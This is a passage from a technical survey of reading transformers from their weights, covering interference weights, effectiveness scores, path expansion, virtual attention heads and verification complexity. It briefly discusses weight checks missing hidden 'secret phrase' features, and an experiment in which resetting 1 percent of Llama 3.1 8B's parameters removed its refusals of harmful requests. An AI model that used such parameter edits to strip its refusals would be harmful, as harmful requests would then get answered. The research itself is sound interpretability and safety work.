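| C | 0.05 | with strength 10, on all of the target's tokens | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| D | −3 | on tokens where it switches the target off | 0 | 0 |

Both scores discard the weight from A, as intended. For the game feature, sorting by TWERA removed many unrelated connections and kept sensible ones, such as those to another game-naming feature and an ultimate frisbee feature.

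Source C has a tenth of B's weight but the same score. Ameisen and colleagues also found in practice that many extremely small virtual weights had high TWERA values. The ranking therefore does more than remove large interference weights, and depends heavily on which features occur together.

Source D shows that the scores can miss inhibitory connections. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for well-known people and things suppress a group of "can't answer" features, and this suppression helps explain when the model makes up an answer. If such a connection always kept its target off, the two features would never be active together, so a filter based on features that are active together would miss it.

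Both scores need data, which is the more basic objection to using them in a weight-based check. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, point out that TWERA is sensitive to the choice of dataset. If a model has a feature for a secret phrase that never appears in the dataset, every connection from that feature scores zero. The filter would then remove the connections that someone searching for hidden behaviour needs to find.

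Restricting the analysis to a narrow task also reduces interference. Ameisen and colleagues ran Claude 3.5 Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only features that were active on at least ten of them. Most of the virtual weights between these features then made sense. For example, features that respond to a 6 and a 9 as final digits have positive weights to features that promote numbers ending in 5. The dependence on data matters less here because the prompts cover every sum in this range, so no untested sum can activate an overlooked feature. But other tasks rarely have so few possible inputs.

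### Attribution graphs avoid the problem one prompt at a time

According to *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, researchers turned to attribution graphs, which cover one prompt each, to avoid interference weights. A graph's nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the likely output tokens, and error terms for whatever the transcoder does not reproduce. The strength of an edge is the source's activation times the total weight of the direct paths to the target, with attention weights and normalization scales frozen. The strengths of the edges into a feature add up to its pre-activation.

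A feature that is inactive on the prompt has no node in the graph, so its virtual weights don't appear, however large they are. In the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, an average token activates 88 of the 10 million features. That leaves fewer than 4,000 pairs at one position, compared with about 50 trillion in the whole set. Interference between two active features stays in the graph, as it should, because it contributes to the output.

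Edges also connect different positions, so even a short prompt can produce millions of them. Ameisen and colleagues therefore prune each graph, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and lowers the share of behaviour it explains by 20 percent. In a test on 20 prompts, they disabled features one by one and compared each effect with the feature's influence in the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the graphs predicted the effects fairly well.

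Each graph explains only one prompt. Because it takes the attention weights as given, it can also omit the most interesting step. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku traces the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't explain why the model attended to it. With the 2021 framework, researchers could explain this step in small models by reading the weights of induction heads. Ameisen and colleagues accept that their method might count as a regression in this case.

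### A one-layer transformer with 331 million virtual weights

The measurements that show which virtual weights are interference take so much compute that they are only practical on a small model. Turner, Wu and Batson built one for their 2026 study, with a single layer, four attention heads, 1,024 ReLU neurons, a residual stream of 256 dimensions, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and 2.9 million parameters in all. It has no normalization and no biases, so every path through the residual stream is a fixed product of matrices.

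They trained a transcoder with 4,096 features to imitate the MLP layer and then calculated every virtual weight between tokens, positions, features and logits. The inputs are the 4,096 tokens plus 1,024 positions, which gives the following numbers:

| Virtual weights | Number |
|---|---|
| From the current token and position to the logits | 21.0 million |
| From the current token and position to the features | 21.0 million |
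| From the features to the logits | 16.8 million |
| From attended tokens and positions, through the four heads, to the logits | 83.9 million |
| From attended tokens and positions, through the four heads, to the features | 83.9 million |
| Between tokens and positions, setting the four heads' attention scores | 104.9 million |

These weights, plus a separate term for the transcoder's error, reproduce the model exactly. The expanded description has over 100 times as many numbers as the model.

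### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues use the definition of interference that depends on the loss. For each weight, they ask how much it changes the model's output and whether that change improves the output.

Effectiveness measures the size of the change. If a is the list of a weight's contributions to all the logits and p the model's output probabilities, then

effectiveness = ½ × E[Var_p(a)]

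Var_p(a) is the variance of the contributions, with each token counted according to its probability. The formula approximates how much removing the weight changes the model's output probabilities, as measured by KL divergence. A weight that adds the same amount to every logit has an effectiveness of zero, because such an addition doesn't change the softmax output.

For a weight w that leads to a single logit j, the formula becomes

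½ × w² × E[s² × p_j × (1 − p_j)]

where s is the activation of the source. For a token, s is 1 when that token is the current one and 0 otherwise. The factor p_j(1 − p_j) is tiny if the model considers the target very unlikely. For example, a weight of 2 toward a token with a probability of 0.0001 scores 0.0002 per use, while a weight of 0.5 toward a token with a probability of 0.3 scores 0.026. The second weight is a quarter of the size and about 130 times as effective.

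One test for a weight that leads to a feature is to recalculate the feature's activation without that weight. This detects a negative weight that keeps the feature switched off, which ERA and TWERA would miss.

Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when the weight is removed. It is positive if the weight improves the predictions and negative if it harms them. For a weight that leads to a single logit, it equals

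E[log(1 − p_j × (1 − e^(−sw))) + s × w × 1(j is correct)]

In the example, the weight of 0.5 lowers the loss by 0.37 nats (the unit of loss when logarithms are natural) if its target is the correct next token, and raises it by 0.13 nats if not. It therefore helps on average if the target is correct more than about 25 percent of the time. Most weights help on some tokens and do harm on others, so it takes a lot of data to tell whether they help or harm on average. Turner and colleagues could estimate effectiveness for all 331 million weights, using about 537 million tokens. Measuring helpfulness for every weight would have taken too much computation even in this tiny model, so they used selected examples and random samples of up to 7,765 weights, which they tested on a billion tokens.

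### When the largest weights mislead

The large weight from "IN" to "utions" can only make predictions worse on the training text, where "utions" never follows "IN". But its effect is small, because other paths keep "utions" improbable. The weight's effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the most effective weights from "IN". As far as Turner and colleagues know, nobody had previously identified an interference weight inside a trained transformer by its effect on the loss.

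Sorting the weights from "IN" by effectiveness puts "T" first and "E" second, and the others in the top group are also plausible capital-letter continuations. This shows what the model learned about "IN" much better than sorting by size does.

Whole paths can also be misleading when read alone. When the model completes "ACETYLCHOLINE", the direct path from the current token and position most strongly favours " Mrs", the attention path favours "ely", and the MLP path favours "ATION". The model predicts the correct token, "E", because all three paths give it a fairly high score.

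A feature's largest weights are sometimes the right ones to read. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights favour the East Asian full stop and the first bytes of Chinese characters, and they are very helpful. Turner and colleagues note that this matches features described in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), an earlier study by the same group, and that weights between features are generally easier to interpret than weights between neurons. For another feature that responds to the ends of words in French and other European languages, the largest weights favour Arabic script. Sorting by effectiveness moves the Arabic tokens down, but some harmful weights remain among the helpful ones near the top.

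A third feature is active on line breaks in blocks of program code. Its main input comes through attention to earlier code and is about equally strong on line breaks and on other white space. Strong negative weights from the other white-space tokens keep the feature from activating on them. The weight from the line-break token itself is small. The largest positive input weights come from positions in the text, but the direct positional input and the positional input that arrives through attention almost cancel, leaving at most about 30 percent of the feature's threshold. Effectiveness ranks the negative white-space weights near the top, whereas a reader looking for the largest positive weights would miss the mechanism and might conclude that the feature responds to a token's position.

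### How many weights can be removed

The most effective weights in all six groups were helpful. Among the 1,111 weights sampled, the most effective helpful weight in each group was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. In the middle of the range, helpful and harmful weights were mixed, so effectiveness alone could not separate them. The distribution also had no gap that would suggest where to separate interference from the rest.

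Turner and colleagues removed weights in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on text outside the training set:

| Share of virtual weights removed | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 45 percent | 0.0001 |
| 70 percent | 0.011 |
| 85 percent | 0.070 |

For comparison, the complete model's loss is 4.94 nats lower than that of uniform guessing. Most of the virtual weights are therefore nearly irrelevant to its performance. Removing the smallest weights first worked far worse overall, which confirms that size is a poor guide. (Nobody can make these deletions in the transformer itself, because each stored parameter contributes to many virtual weights.)

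Pruning 85 percent of the virtual weights leaves about 50 million, or 17 for every parameter of the original model. When Turner and colleagues pruned all but 1 percent, leaving about as many virtual weights as the original model has parameters, performance suffered badly.

A better score would probably not help much. In the sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6 percent had positive mean helpfulness. Many of these averages are too close to zero for their sign to be certain, but clearly helpful weights still make up tens of percent of the total. The combined harm of the harmful weights was only about 8 percent of the combined benefit of the helpful ones.

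The prospects improve if one gives up many slightly helpful weights. Keeping the most helpful 2.43 percent (about 8 million weights) would preserve 90 percent of the summed helpfulness, and keeping 13.6 percent (about 45 million) would preserve 99 percent. These figures are estimates from the sample and, like the totals in the toy model, ignore how weights interact.

### Why the remaining weights are still too many

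Turner and colleagues conclude that reading a whole model from its weights requires identifying interference, but that doing so is not enough. Filtering out interference weights helps with the problem of misleading weights but still leaves too many terms to read.

They suspect that the choice of units is at fault. Suppose that each of 500 tokens that end French words makes each of 500 tokens that begin French words more likely. Describing this token by token takes 250,000 weights, all of them helpful, so no filter should remove any. With one intermediate unit meaning "a French word has just ended", 1,000 weights are enough. The two measures would help to recognize a better description of a model, because most of that description's weights would be ineffective or harmful and the rest would be few enough to read.

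This explanation is plausible, but nobody has yet found such a description for the model, and the density could have other causes. The transcoder still has several features with more than one meaning, and the attention heads probably mix several functions. The transformer was also undertrained, since its loss was still falling when training stopped after one pass through 98 million tokens. In Olah and colleagues' copying model, interference weights became more regular with longer training, so the proportions might change in a fully trained language model. These problems hardly affect the "IN" example, because tokens and logits need no transcoder and the training text shows directly that "utions" never follows.

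It is harder to say what the percentages imply for large models, which have dozens of layers and usually use normalization. Turner and colleagues say their measures may be useful for effects on the logits in other models, but do not scale well to the other connections in frontier models.

The measures also depend on the text used to calculate them. The formula for effectiveness contains the target's probability, so the same weight would become far more effective in an unusual text that made "utions" plausible after "IN". The pruning results therefore hold only for text like the training data.

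### Learning which weights to keep

All the scores so far rate one weight at a time, although weights can interact when several are removed together. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, instead train the scores by gradient descent. Each step draws a random budget k, the number of weights to keep. The method then multiplies each weight by a factor between 0 and 1,

σ(score + c)

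where σ is the logistic function and c is a constant chosen so that the factors add up to k. With three weights whose scores are 2, 0 and −2, a budget of 1 gives factors of 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04, and a budget of 2 gives 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. Training adjusts the scores to keep the loss low for every budget, and the result is a single ranking of all the weights.

Arora and colleagues tested this on their own version of the 2025 toy model in which 128 features pass through 16 dimensions. They kept its first matrix fixed at random values because this reproduced the original behaviour most reliably. Their method and expected gradients, an older technique that averages gradients, identified the important weights far better than weight size, ERA or TWERA did. When they kept only the weights ranked highest by one version of their method, the model had a lower loss than the complete model, because the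 removed weights included interference weights whose combined effect was harmful.

The comparison favours their method somewhat, since the method trains on the same kind of loss that the final test measures. The one-layer transformer also has about 20,000 times as many virtual weights as the toy model. The method can run on much larger models when it scores whole rows of the stored matrices. Arora and colleagues used it to choose 1 percent of the parameters in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and reset them to their values before instruction training. The model then stopped refusing harmful requests but kept most of its abilities. That experiment located a change caused by training but did not separate interference from real connections.

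### Reading only the outliers in larger models

Golimblevskaia and colleagues take a simpler approach in GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. They assume that a virtual weight is meaningful only if it is much larger than the others. For each transcoder feature, their method WeightLens selects tokens whose weights to the feature lie at least 4 or 4.5 standard deviations from the average, depending on the model. It also finds earlier features whose weights to this one lie at least 3 standard deviations from the average, and adds the tokens that describe them.

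WeightLens then runs the model on each candidate token and drops the token if the feature stays inactive. This takes far less data than ERA or TWERA, but it still relies on inputs. Golimblevskaia and colleagues report that, for features that respond to particular tokens regardless of context, the resulting descriptions are as good as or better than those from activation-based methods. The weights alone can be misleading for the many features that do depend on context.

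The method also uses the same outlier rule to list the tokens that a feature promotes in the output. It cannot validate these tokens, and Golimblevskaia and colleagues warn that they may be noisy. The one-layer transformer suggests why a size threshold is risky here. The direct weights from "IN" to the logits are roughly normally distributed, and the largest is only about three times the median size. A threshold of 4 standard deviations would probably exclude "utions", but it would also exclude "T" and "E", whose weights are even smaller.

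## Paths through many layers: the terms multiply and their coefficients vary

Turner and colleagues needed 331 million virtual weights to describe a transformer with a single layer. In a deeper model, each layer reads what all the earlier layers added to the residual stream, so a token can influence the output through many more routes. Elhage and colleagues use a technique they call path expansion to write the logits as a sum with one term for each route. For attention-only models the sum is exact, but the number of terms grows exponentially with depth, and the terms' coefficients change with the input text.

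### Multiplying out the layers

Take a model with one attention layer and no normalization. For each head h, let M_h be the fixed matrix W_O W_V, and let A_h be the table of attention weights between positions. The layer passes the stream on unchanged and adds the heads' outputs to it, so the logits are

W_U (1 + sum over h of A_h M_h) W_E

A_h mixes positions and M_h changes the vector at each position, so it makes no difference which we apply first. Multiplying out the bracket gives

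W_U W_E + sum over h of A_h (W_U M_h W_E)

The direct path, W_U W_E, is the table of the zero-layer transformer. Each head contributes one further table, weighted by its attention.

A second attention layer adds a second bracket. If g runs over the heads of that layer, the logits are

W_U (1 + sum over g of A_g M_g) (1 + sum over h of A_h M_h) W_E

With one head in each layer, this multiplies out to four terms:

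| Route | Depends on the text | Fixed table |
|---|---|---|
| No head | nothing | W_U W_E |
| Head h only | A_h | W_U M_h W_E |
| Head g only | A_g | W_U M_g W_E |
| Head h, then head g | A_g A_h | W_U M_g M_h W_E |

On the longest path, head h moves information to a position and head g moves it onward. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head, because it has its own attention pattern, A_g A_h, and its own matrix, M_g M_h. If both heads put 90 percent of their attention on the previous token, the virtual head puts 81 percent of its attention on the token two positions back. Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that attend to the previous token but none that attend two tokens back, perhaps because virtual heads already attend there.

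### Counting the routes

GPT-2 Small has 12 layers with 12 heads each. At every layer, a route either skips the heads or goes through one of them, which makes 13 options. Through heads alone there are therefore 13¹² routes, or about 2.3 × 10¹³. Most of them are long:

| Heads on the route | Number of routes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 144 |
| 2 | 9,504 |
| 3 | 380,160 |
| 11 | 8.9 × 10¹² |
| 12 | 8.9 × 10¹² |

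Each route has a table with about 2.5 billion entries, so even the 144 tables for single heads are far too large to read. The expansion makes the effects of tokens on logits explicit, but it adds no new information, since every table is a product of the same few matrices.

If routes can also pass through or skip each layer's MLP, every block offers 13 × 2 = 26 options, and the number of routes rises to 26¹², or about 9.5 × 10¹⁶. But these routes do not add up to the model's output, because an MLP layer does not act separately on the terms of a sum. If one route contributes 2 to a ReLU unit's input and another contributes −3, the unit outputs ReLU(2 − 3) = 0, whereas treating the routes separately would give ReLU(2) + ReLU(−3) = 2. We can restore the sum by recording the gates for one text and holding them fixed, but the resulting sum is valid only for that text.

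### Expanding through nonlinear layers without data

In *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) expand a model through its nonlinear layers without recording anything. They approximate each layer by polynomials, one around each incoming contribution, and take a weighted average of the results. The simplest version replaces f(a + b) with a weighted average of f(a) and f(b). For f(x) = x², a = 1 and b = 2, the true value is 9, but any such average lies between 1 and 4. The method adds the difference as a separate remainder, so the total is exact.

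The remainder is zero in a linear residual network, where L blocks give exactly 2^L paths. Chen, Xu and colleagues caution that in other networks it is not guaranteed to shrink, even with higher-degree polynomials. The expansion is also not unique, so two researchers could divide the same output among the paths differently.

One can still use the method to compute tables for the whole vocabulary. In OLMo-7B, for example, the path from the embedding through the third MLP layer to the unembedding promotes the ending "-ing". When Chen, Xu and colleagues disabled components to check the roles they had read from such tables, the relevant logits fell in every case. The evidence is much weaker for attention heads, because disabling the four heads they list lowered the logits by only 0.0001 to 0.157. The researchers suggest that other components may do the same job, and that they had read only some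 of the paths through each head.

They also compared Llama-2-7B with its chat version, which developers had trained to avoid toxic language. On a standard toxicity test, the original scored 21.25 and the chat version scored 0. But the probability that the bigram tables assign to toxic word pairs hardly changed, from 0.03445 to 0.03377, which suggests that the training had hidden the associations rather than removed them. The chat version also produced toxic text for 84 percent of the hardest prompts designed to provoke it, compared with 88 percent for the original, which supports this reading. The tables alone are weaker evidence, because they omit the longer paths that might suppress the associations.

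### Polynomial layers have fixed coefficients, but too many

A layer whose outputs are polynomials of its inputs, such as a bilinear layer, splits into separate terms. Squaring a + b gives a² + 2ab + b², with one term for each contribution and one for the pair. The coefficients are the same for every input, so a network of such layers has an exact expansion that can be computed without data.

But stacking them multiplies the degree. Suppose each layer adds the square of its input to the stream, so that x becomes x + x². After a second layer, the result is

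x + 2x² + 2x³ + x⁴

L quadratic layers give a polynomial of degree up to 2^L, which is 4,096 for 12 layers. The number of possible coefficients grows even faster when there are many inputs. With 768 inputs, the polynomial for one layer can have 296,065 coefficients for each output, the polynomial for two layers about 15 billion, and for three about 3 × 10¹⁸. The effect of an input now has a fixed description, but it soon becomes too long to read.

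### The coefficients of a path depend on the text

Attention-only models avoid the MLP's problem only along the routes that carry information to the output. Even on these routes, the coefficient of a route through 12 heads is a product of 12 attention patterns.

To compute the attention patterns from the weights, we also have to expand the attention scores. A head's score for two positions depends on the residual stream at both. In the second layer of a model with 12 heads per layer, each stream is a sum of 13 terms, so the score is a sum over 13 × 13 = 169 pairs of terms. By the twelfth layer, each stream is a sum of 13¹¹ terms, so the score is a sum over about 3.2 × 10²⁴ pairs. The softmax then combines the scores for all positions, so the attention patterns are not sums over paths.

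Kamath and colleagues encountered the same growth when they tried to find out which heads carry the influence between two features on a prompt. They solved this by describing the residual stream in terms of features at every layer, so that each connection passes through a single attention layer. But the connections through MLP layers are then no longer linear and may hold only for that prompt.

This allowed Kamath and colleagues to explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku attends to "Sally" after the second "Aunt" in the earlier example. The relevant heads respond both to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the features for such names from the "Sally" side of the comparison, the model predicted generic aunts' names instead. They had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10 percent of all heads. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, fewer than half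 as many were enough, probably because later heads otherwise compensate. Their method can list what contributes to each score, but a person still has to work out which positions drew attention away from which others.

### Four strings that skip-trigrams cannot predict

Competition between positions matters even in a one-layer model. Elhage and colleagues describe one-layer attention-only models as a bigram table plus skip-trigrams, which they read directly from the weights. In a skip-trigram, such as "keep … in mind", an earlier token and the current token together change the score of the next one. Other researchers objected that one-layer models can do more than this, and that the tables cannot be understood without the data.

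Suppose the training text consists of four strings, ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT, and the model has to predict the last letter. Each skip-trigram adds a fixed amount to the score of T minus the score of F. Let a, b, c and d be these amounts for the earlier letters A, B, C and D, with any constant included in a and b. The model needs a + c and b + d to be positive, and a + d and b + c to be negative. But each pair of sums adds up to a + b + c + d, which cannot be both positive and negative. So no set of skip-trigrams predicts the last letter of all four strings.

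A transformer with one layer and two heads can. The table shows the attention score that each head gives to an earlier letter when the current letter is Q, and the letter it promotes if it attends there:

| Letter | Score in head 1 | Head 1 promotes | Score in head 2 | Head 2 promotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −10 | nothing | 10 | nothing |
| B | 10 | nothing | −10 | nothing |
| C | 0 | T | 0 | F |
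| D | 0 | F | 0 | T |
| Q | −10 | nothing | −10 | nothing |

In ACQ, head 1 attends almost entirely to C and promotes T, while head 2 attends to A and does nothing. In BCQ, head 1 attends to B and does nothing, while head 2 attends to C and promotes F. C therefore promotes T after A and F after B, although A and B promote nothing themselves. Attention weights sum to one, so a letter can change the output just by taking attention away from another letter.

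A language model could use the same mechanism. For example, a head might suggest related nouns in news articles but have no effect in Python code, because there it attends strongly to Python keywords and adds nothing when it does. Someone who read the head's skip-trigrams one by one would expect it to suggest nouns in Python code too.

One of the framework's authors replied that skip-trigrams compete for attention much as proteins compete to bind to a molecule. A table of binding strengths is correct even though a strong binder can block a weak one. On this view, the skip-trigram tables are likewise the right description, and competition is a second-order interaction that readers have to keep in mind. The tables also hold for unfamiliar inputs. Researchers can later combine them with facts about the data, such as which tokens occur together, to get a simpler account of what the model does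 in practice. An account based only on the data might omit a competitor that never appears there.

Both sides agree that the two tables and the softmax formula determine a one-layer model's output for every text, so a reader can check from the weights that the example predicts all four strings. The objection is right that the entry for C has no fixed effect on the prediction, but this does not make data necessary in principle. The two sides still disagree about whether anyone can understand a large model this way without first using data to find out which competitors matter. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has too many combinations to examine one by one, as we can with four strings. An informal investigation of trained one-layer models found that skip-trigrams describe them only moderately well.

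### Removing all paths above a given length

None of this would matter much if most paths had almost no effect. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues devised a way to test whether that is the case without calculating the paths one by one. They first run the model on a text and save its attention patterns. In every later run, they force the heads to use the saved patterns and record each head's output, but add something else to the stream in its place. In the first of these runs they add zero, so only the direct path reaches the logits. In each run after that, they add the outputs recorded in the previous run.

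An invented example with a single position shows why this works. Let the embedding be 1, and let the model have two layers, each with one head that multiplies its input by 0.5:

| Added by the two heads | Final stream | Routes included |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 1 | direct path |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 2 | routes through at most one head |
| 0.5 and 0.75 | 2.25 | all routes |

The second head's output rises to 0.75 because its input now includes what the first head added. Each run therefore allows routes through one more head than the run before, and the change in the loss measures what those longer routes contribute. A model with 12 layers needs 14 runs, instead of a separate calculation for each of 2.3 × 10¹³ terms.

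In their two-layer model, the virtual attention heads had only a small effect on the loss, even combined. Most of the benefit from attention came from single heads in the second layer. The test doesn't measure how heads influence each other's attention, because it uses the complete model's attention patterns throughout. The induction heads in this model needed a first-layer head to locate their targets, but the test doesn't show this dependence because the saved patterns already include its effect.

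Elhage and colleagues also used the weights to measure how strongly each second-layer head reads what each first-layer head writes. They compared the size of the product of the two heads' matrices with the sizes of the matrices themselves. The original figure showed substantial connections to only one first-layer head, which attends to the previous token. They later published a correction because their software had reordered the matrices to save time. Reordering preserves a product's nonzero eigenvalues but can change its size, since AB can be nonzero even if BA is zero. The faulty measure happened to be especially sensitive to the connection that induction heads need and to filter out others. In the corrected figure, two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The bug affected only this figure, so it doesn't change the result about virtual heads.

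### Virtual heads and depth in larger models

Elhage and colleagues suspected that virtual heads would matter more in larger models, because virtual heads multiply faster than ordinary heads as models grow, and because an ordinary head typically carries 64 or 128 dimensions, which is wasteful for passing on something as small as the tense of a sentence.

Some evidence now supports this. Given "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", GPT-2 Small should continue with "Alice". *Interpretability in the Wild*, an earlier study by Wang and others, traced the model's ability to do this to a circuit of 26 attention heads. *Talking Heads* (2024) describes one connection in that circuit, between a head in layer 3 that detects a repeated name and a head in layer 7 that carries that information onward. Together they form a virtual attention head. *Benchmarking and Understanding Compositional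 Relational Reasoning of LLMs* (2024) reports that such pairs form critical paths in Vicuna-33B.

*Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016) examined whether much longer paths matter in an image-recognition network with 54 residual modules. The network has 2⁵⁴ paths, and more than 95 percent of them go through 19 to 35 modules. But almost all the gradient that reached the input came along paths with 5 to 17 modules, which make up only 0.45 percent of the total, or about 80 trillion paths. A network trained only on paths of roughly these lengths had an error rate of 5.96 percent, compared with 6.10 percent for the full network.

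Path counting suits the gradient better than the output, because the derivative of a stack of layers is a product of matrices, which multiplies out exactly even when the layers are nonlinear. But those matrices depend on the input, and the gradient describes only the response to small changes, so a path with little gradient may still affect the output. Veit and colleagues also found that deleting a single module, which removes half of all paths, usually made no noticeable difference to accuracy. Deleting any layer of a conventional network without skip connections reduced it to guessing.

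For language models, the closest measurements are of layers, not paths. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) measured how skipping one layer changes the computations of all later layers, and concluded that current models underuse the second half of their layers. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) found that models of different sizes use a similar share of their depth. That share did not increase on harder tasks, and it was no larger in DeepSeek-R1 models, which are trained for reasoning, than in their Qwen-2.5 counterparts.

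These results make it plausible that most long routes contribute little on ordinary text. They do not show this for individual routes, because skipping one of 12 attention layers removes 12 of every 13 routes at once, and their effects may cancel. No study seems to have measured how much routes of each length contribute in a large language model.

### Few paths on one text, or few on any text

Researchers can rank the paths on a single text. In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) run a model once, hold its attention patterns and activations fixed, and work backwards layer by layer, dividing the credit for a prediction among the components that produced it. They tested this on 100 prompts like the one about Alice and Bob. For the three connections they checked, the earlier heads that Wang and others named appeared in at least 95 percent of cases, with a median rank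 of 3 or better among all the earlier heads ranked.

A path can rank high without mattering for the task. Components in the model's first layer received a lot of credit on every prompt, so Chen, Plaat and van Stein compared the prompts with similar ones that lacked the task. Without the task, heads from the known circuit in layers 2 to 6 appeared among the contributors 30 to 70 percentage points less often, while the frequency of first-layer components hardly changed. The ranking also depends on a convention, because the method gives equal credit to a head's query, key and value.

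Even a perfect ranking would describe only the text in question. Suppose GPT-2 Small used just ten of its 9,504 two-head routes on each text, but the ten varied so much that every route was used on some text. Each explanation would be short, but a description of the whole model would need all 9,504. A weight-based check becomes manageable only if the same few paths are enough for every input.

The 2021 test measured the average loss over many texts, which does not settle this either, because a path can be vital on rare inputs while barely changing the average. For example, removing a path that responds to a secret phrase might raise the loss by 5 nats on one token in a million, which would raise the average by only 0.000005 nats.

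Proving that long paths are negligible on every input would require a limit on their contributions that follows from the weights. Such a limit is easy to find for a single path in an attention-only model without normalization, because attention averages vectors, and an average is never longer than the longest vector in it. Suppose each head's matrix shrinks every vector to at most a tenth of its length. A path through 12 heads can then contribute at most a trillionth of the length of the longest embedding vector. But there are 8.9 trillion such paths, so together they could still contribute up to 8.9 times that length. Ruling this out would require showing from the weights that the contributions mostly cancel.

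## What can be proved about a network from its weights

The strictest weight-based check is a proof that a claim holds on every input, as a proof that long paths are negligible would have to show. Activation functions make such proofs hard to find in general, but researchers have found some for particular small networks. A good explanation of a network can make the proof much shorter.

### Why guarantees for all inputs are hard

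Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, ask whether any input to a ReLU network meets a given set of linear conditions on the network's input and output. For example, the conditions might be that every entry of the input is between 0 and 1 and that the first output is larger than 10. Proving that no input meets both conditions guarantees that the first output never exceeds 10 for inputs in that range.

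They show that this problem is NP-complete. A problem is in the class NP if every yes answer has a short proof that is quick to check. Here the proof is the input itself, which anyone can check by running the network on it. NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class because every other NP problem can be translated into them. A fast method for one would therefore give a fast method for every problem in NP. A method is fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody has found such a method for an NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists (the assumption P ≠ NP). A guarantee requires a no answer, and nobody knows how to give a short proof of every no answer.

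The argument turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle, 3-SAT, consists of clauses such as "x1 or x2 or not x3", and asks whether some choice of true and false makes all of them true. One ReLU unit is enough for each clause:

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3)

Each q is either a variable or, if the clause negates it, 1 minus that variable. If at least one q is 1, the ReLU outputs 0 and y is 1. If all three are 0, y is 0. With n clauses, the y values sum to n only if every clause is true, so the network can output n exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

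Linear conditions can keep an input between 0 and 1 but cannot force it to be exactly 0 or 1, so the network needs an extra part to do this. The part that Katz and colleagues describe also accepts 0.5. Requiring x − ReLU(2x − 1) to equal zero fixes this, because for x between 0 and 1 the expression is zero only at 0 and 1.

The difficulty comes entirely from the gates. Within a single gate pattern the network is affine, so standard methods for linear conditions can quickly determine whether a suitable input exists. But in the worst case, every known method must try a number of patterns that grows exponentially with the number of gates.

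### Questions about one input

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares how hard it is to answer questions about three kinds of model: perceptrons, free binary decision diagrams, and MLPs with ReLU units. A perceptron adds up weighted inputs and outputs yes if the total reaches a threshold. A free binary decision diagram generalizes a decision tree and tests inputs one at a time, never testing the same one twice. All three kinds take inputs of 0 or 1 and output yes or no, and all weights are rational numbers.

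| Question | Perceptron | Decision diagram | ReLU MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k inputs change the answer? | fast | fast | NP-complete |
| Do these particular inputs settle the answer, whatever the others are? | fast | fast | coNP-complete |
| Do some k or fewer of the inputs settle the answer? | fast | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| If some inputs are left open, how many ways of filling them in give a yes? | #P-complete | fast | #P-complete |

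(For coNP problems it is the no answers that have short proofs. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems would probably stay hard even for a computer that could solve NP problems instantly, and #P is the class of counting problems that corresponds to NP.)

The first row shows why fixed effects help. In a perceptron, flipping an input changes the total by the same amount whatever the other inputs are. One can therefore find the smallest change that turns a yes into a no by flipping inputs one at a time, starting with the one that lowers the total most, until the answer changes. In an MLP, flipping one input can change what flipping another does, so this shortcut fails.

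But fixed effects do not make every question easy, as the last row shows. A perceptron has no hidden gates, yet counting exactly how many of its 2^n possible inputs reach the threshold is as hard as it is for an MLP. Barceló and colleagues also prove that some questions are harder for deep MLPs than for shallow ones. They do not claim that computational complexity is the right measure of interpretability. Most other definitions tie interpretability to human understanding.

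Checking a circuit, a small part of a network proposed as the explanation of a behaviour, can be as hard as proving the guarantees above. Suppose we give the 3-SAT network a final unit that outputs 1 if all the clauses are true and 0 otherwise. Someone claims that the circuit for this output is empty because the output is always 0. Confirming this for every input means proving that the puzzle has no solution. Checking it on a fixed list of inputs takes only as long as running the network on each of them. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham have analysed the complexity of finding circuits, and *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proposes an automated search with provable guarantees.

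### From the worst case to trained networks

If P ≠ NP, these theorems imply that no method can check every network quickly. They do not show that any particular trained network is hard to check, because the proofs use networks built to encode logic problems. The theorems are also no reason to prefer testing on data, which cannot rule out a bad input either.

Katz and colleagues checked real networks even though they had proved the problem computationally hard. Their program, Reluplex, treats the values before and after each ReLU as two variables, which may temporarily violate the ReLU function. It corrects these violations one at a time and splits the problem into an open-gate case and a closed-gate case only when repeated corrections to a unit fail, so many units never need a split.

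"Reluplex: An Efficient SMT Solver for Verifying Deep Neural Networks" applies its solver to 45 networks from a prototype system that warns aircraft of collisions. Each network has 300 ReLU units, which allow 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) on/off patterns. The solver proved several properties, including that the networks always report "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away.

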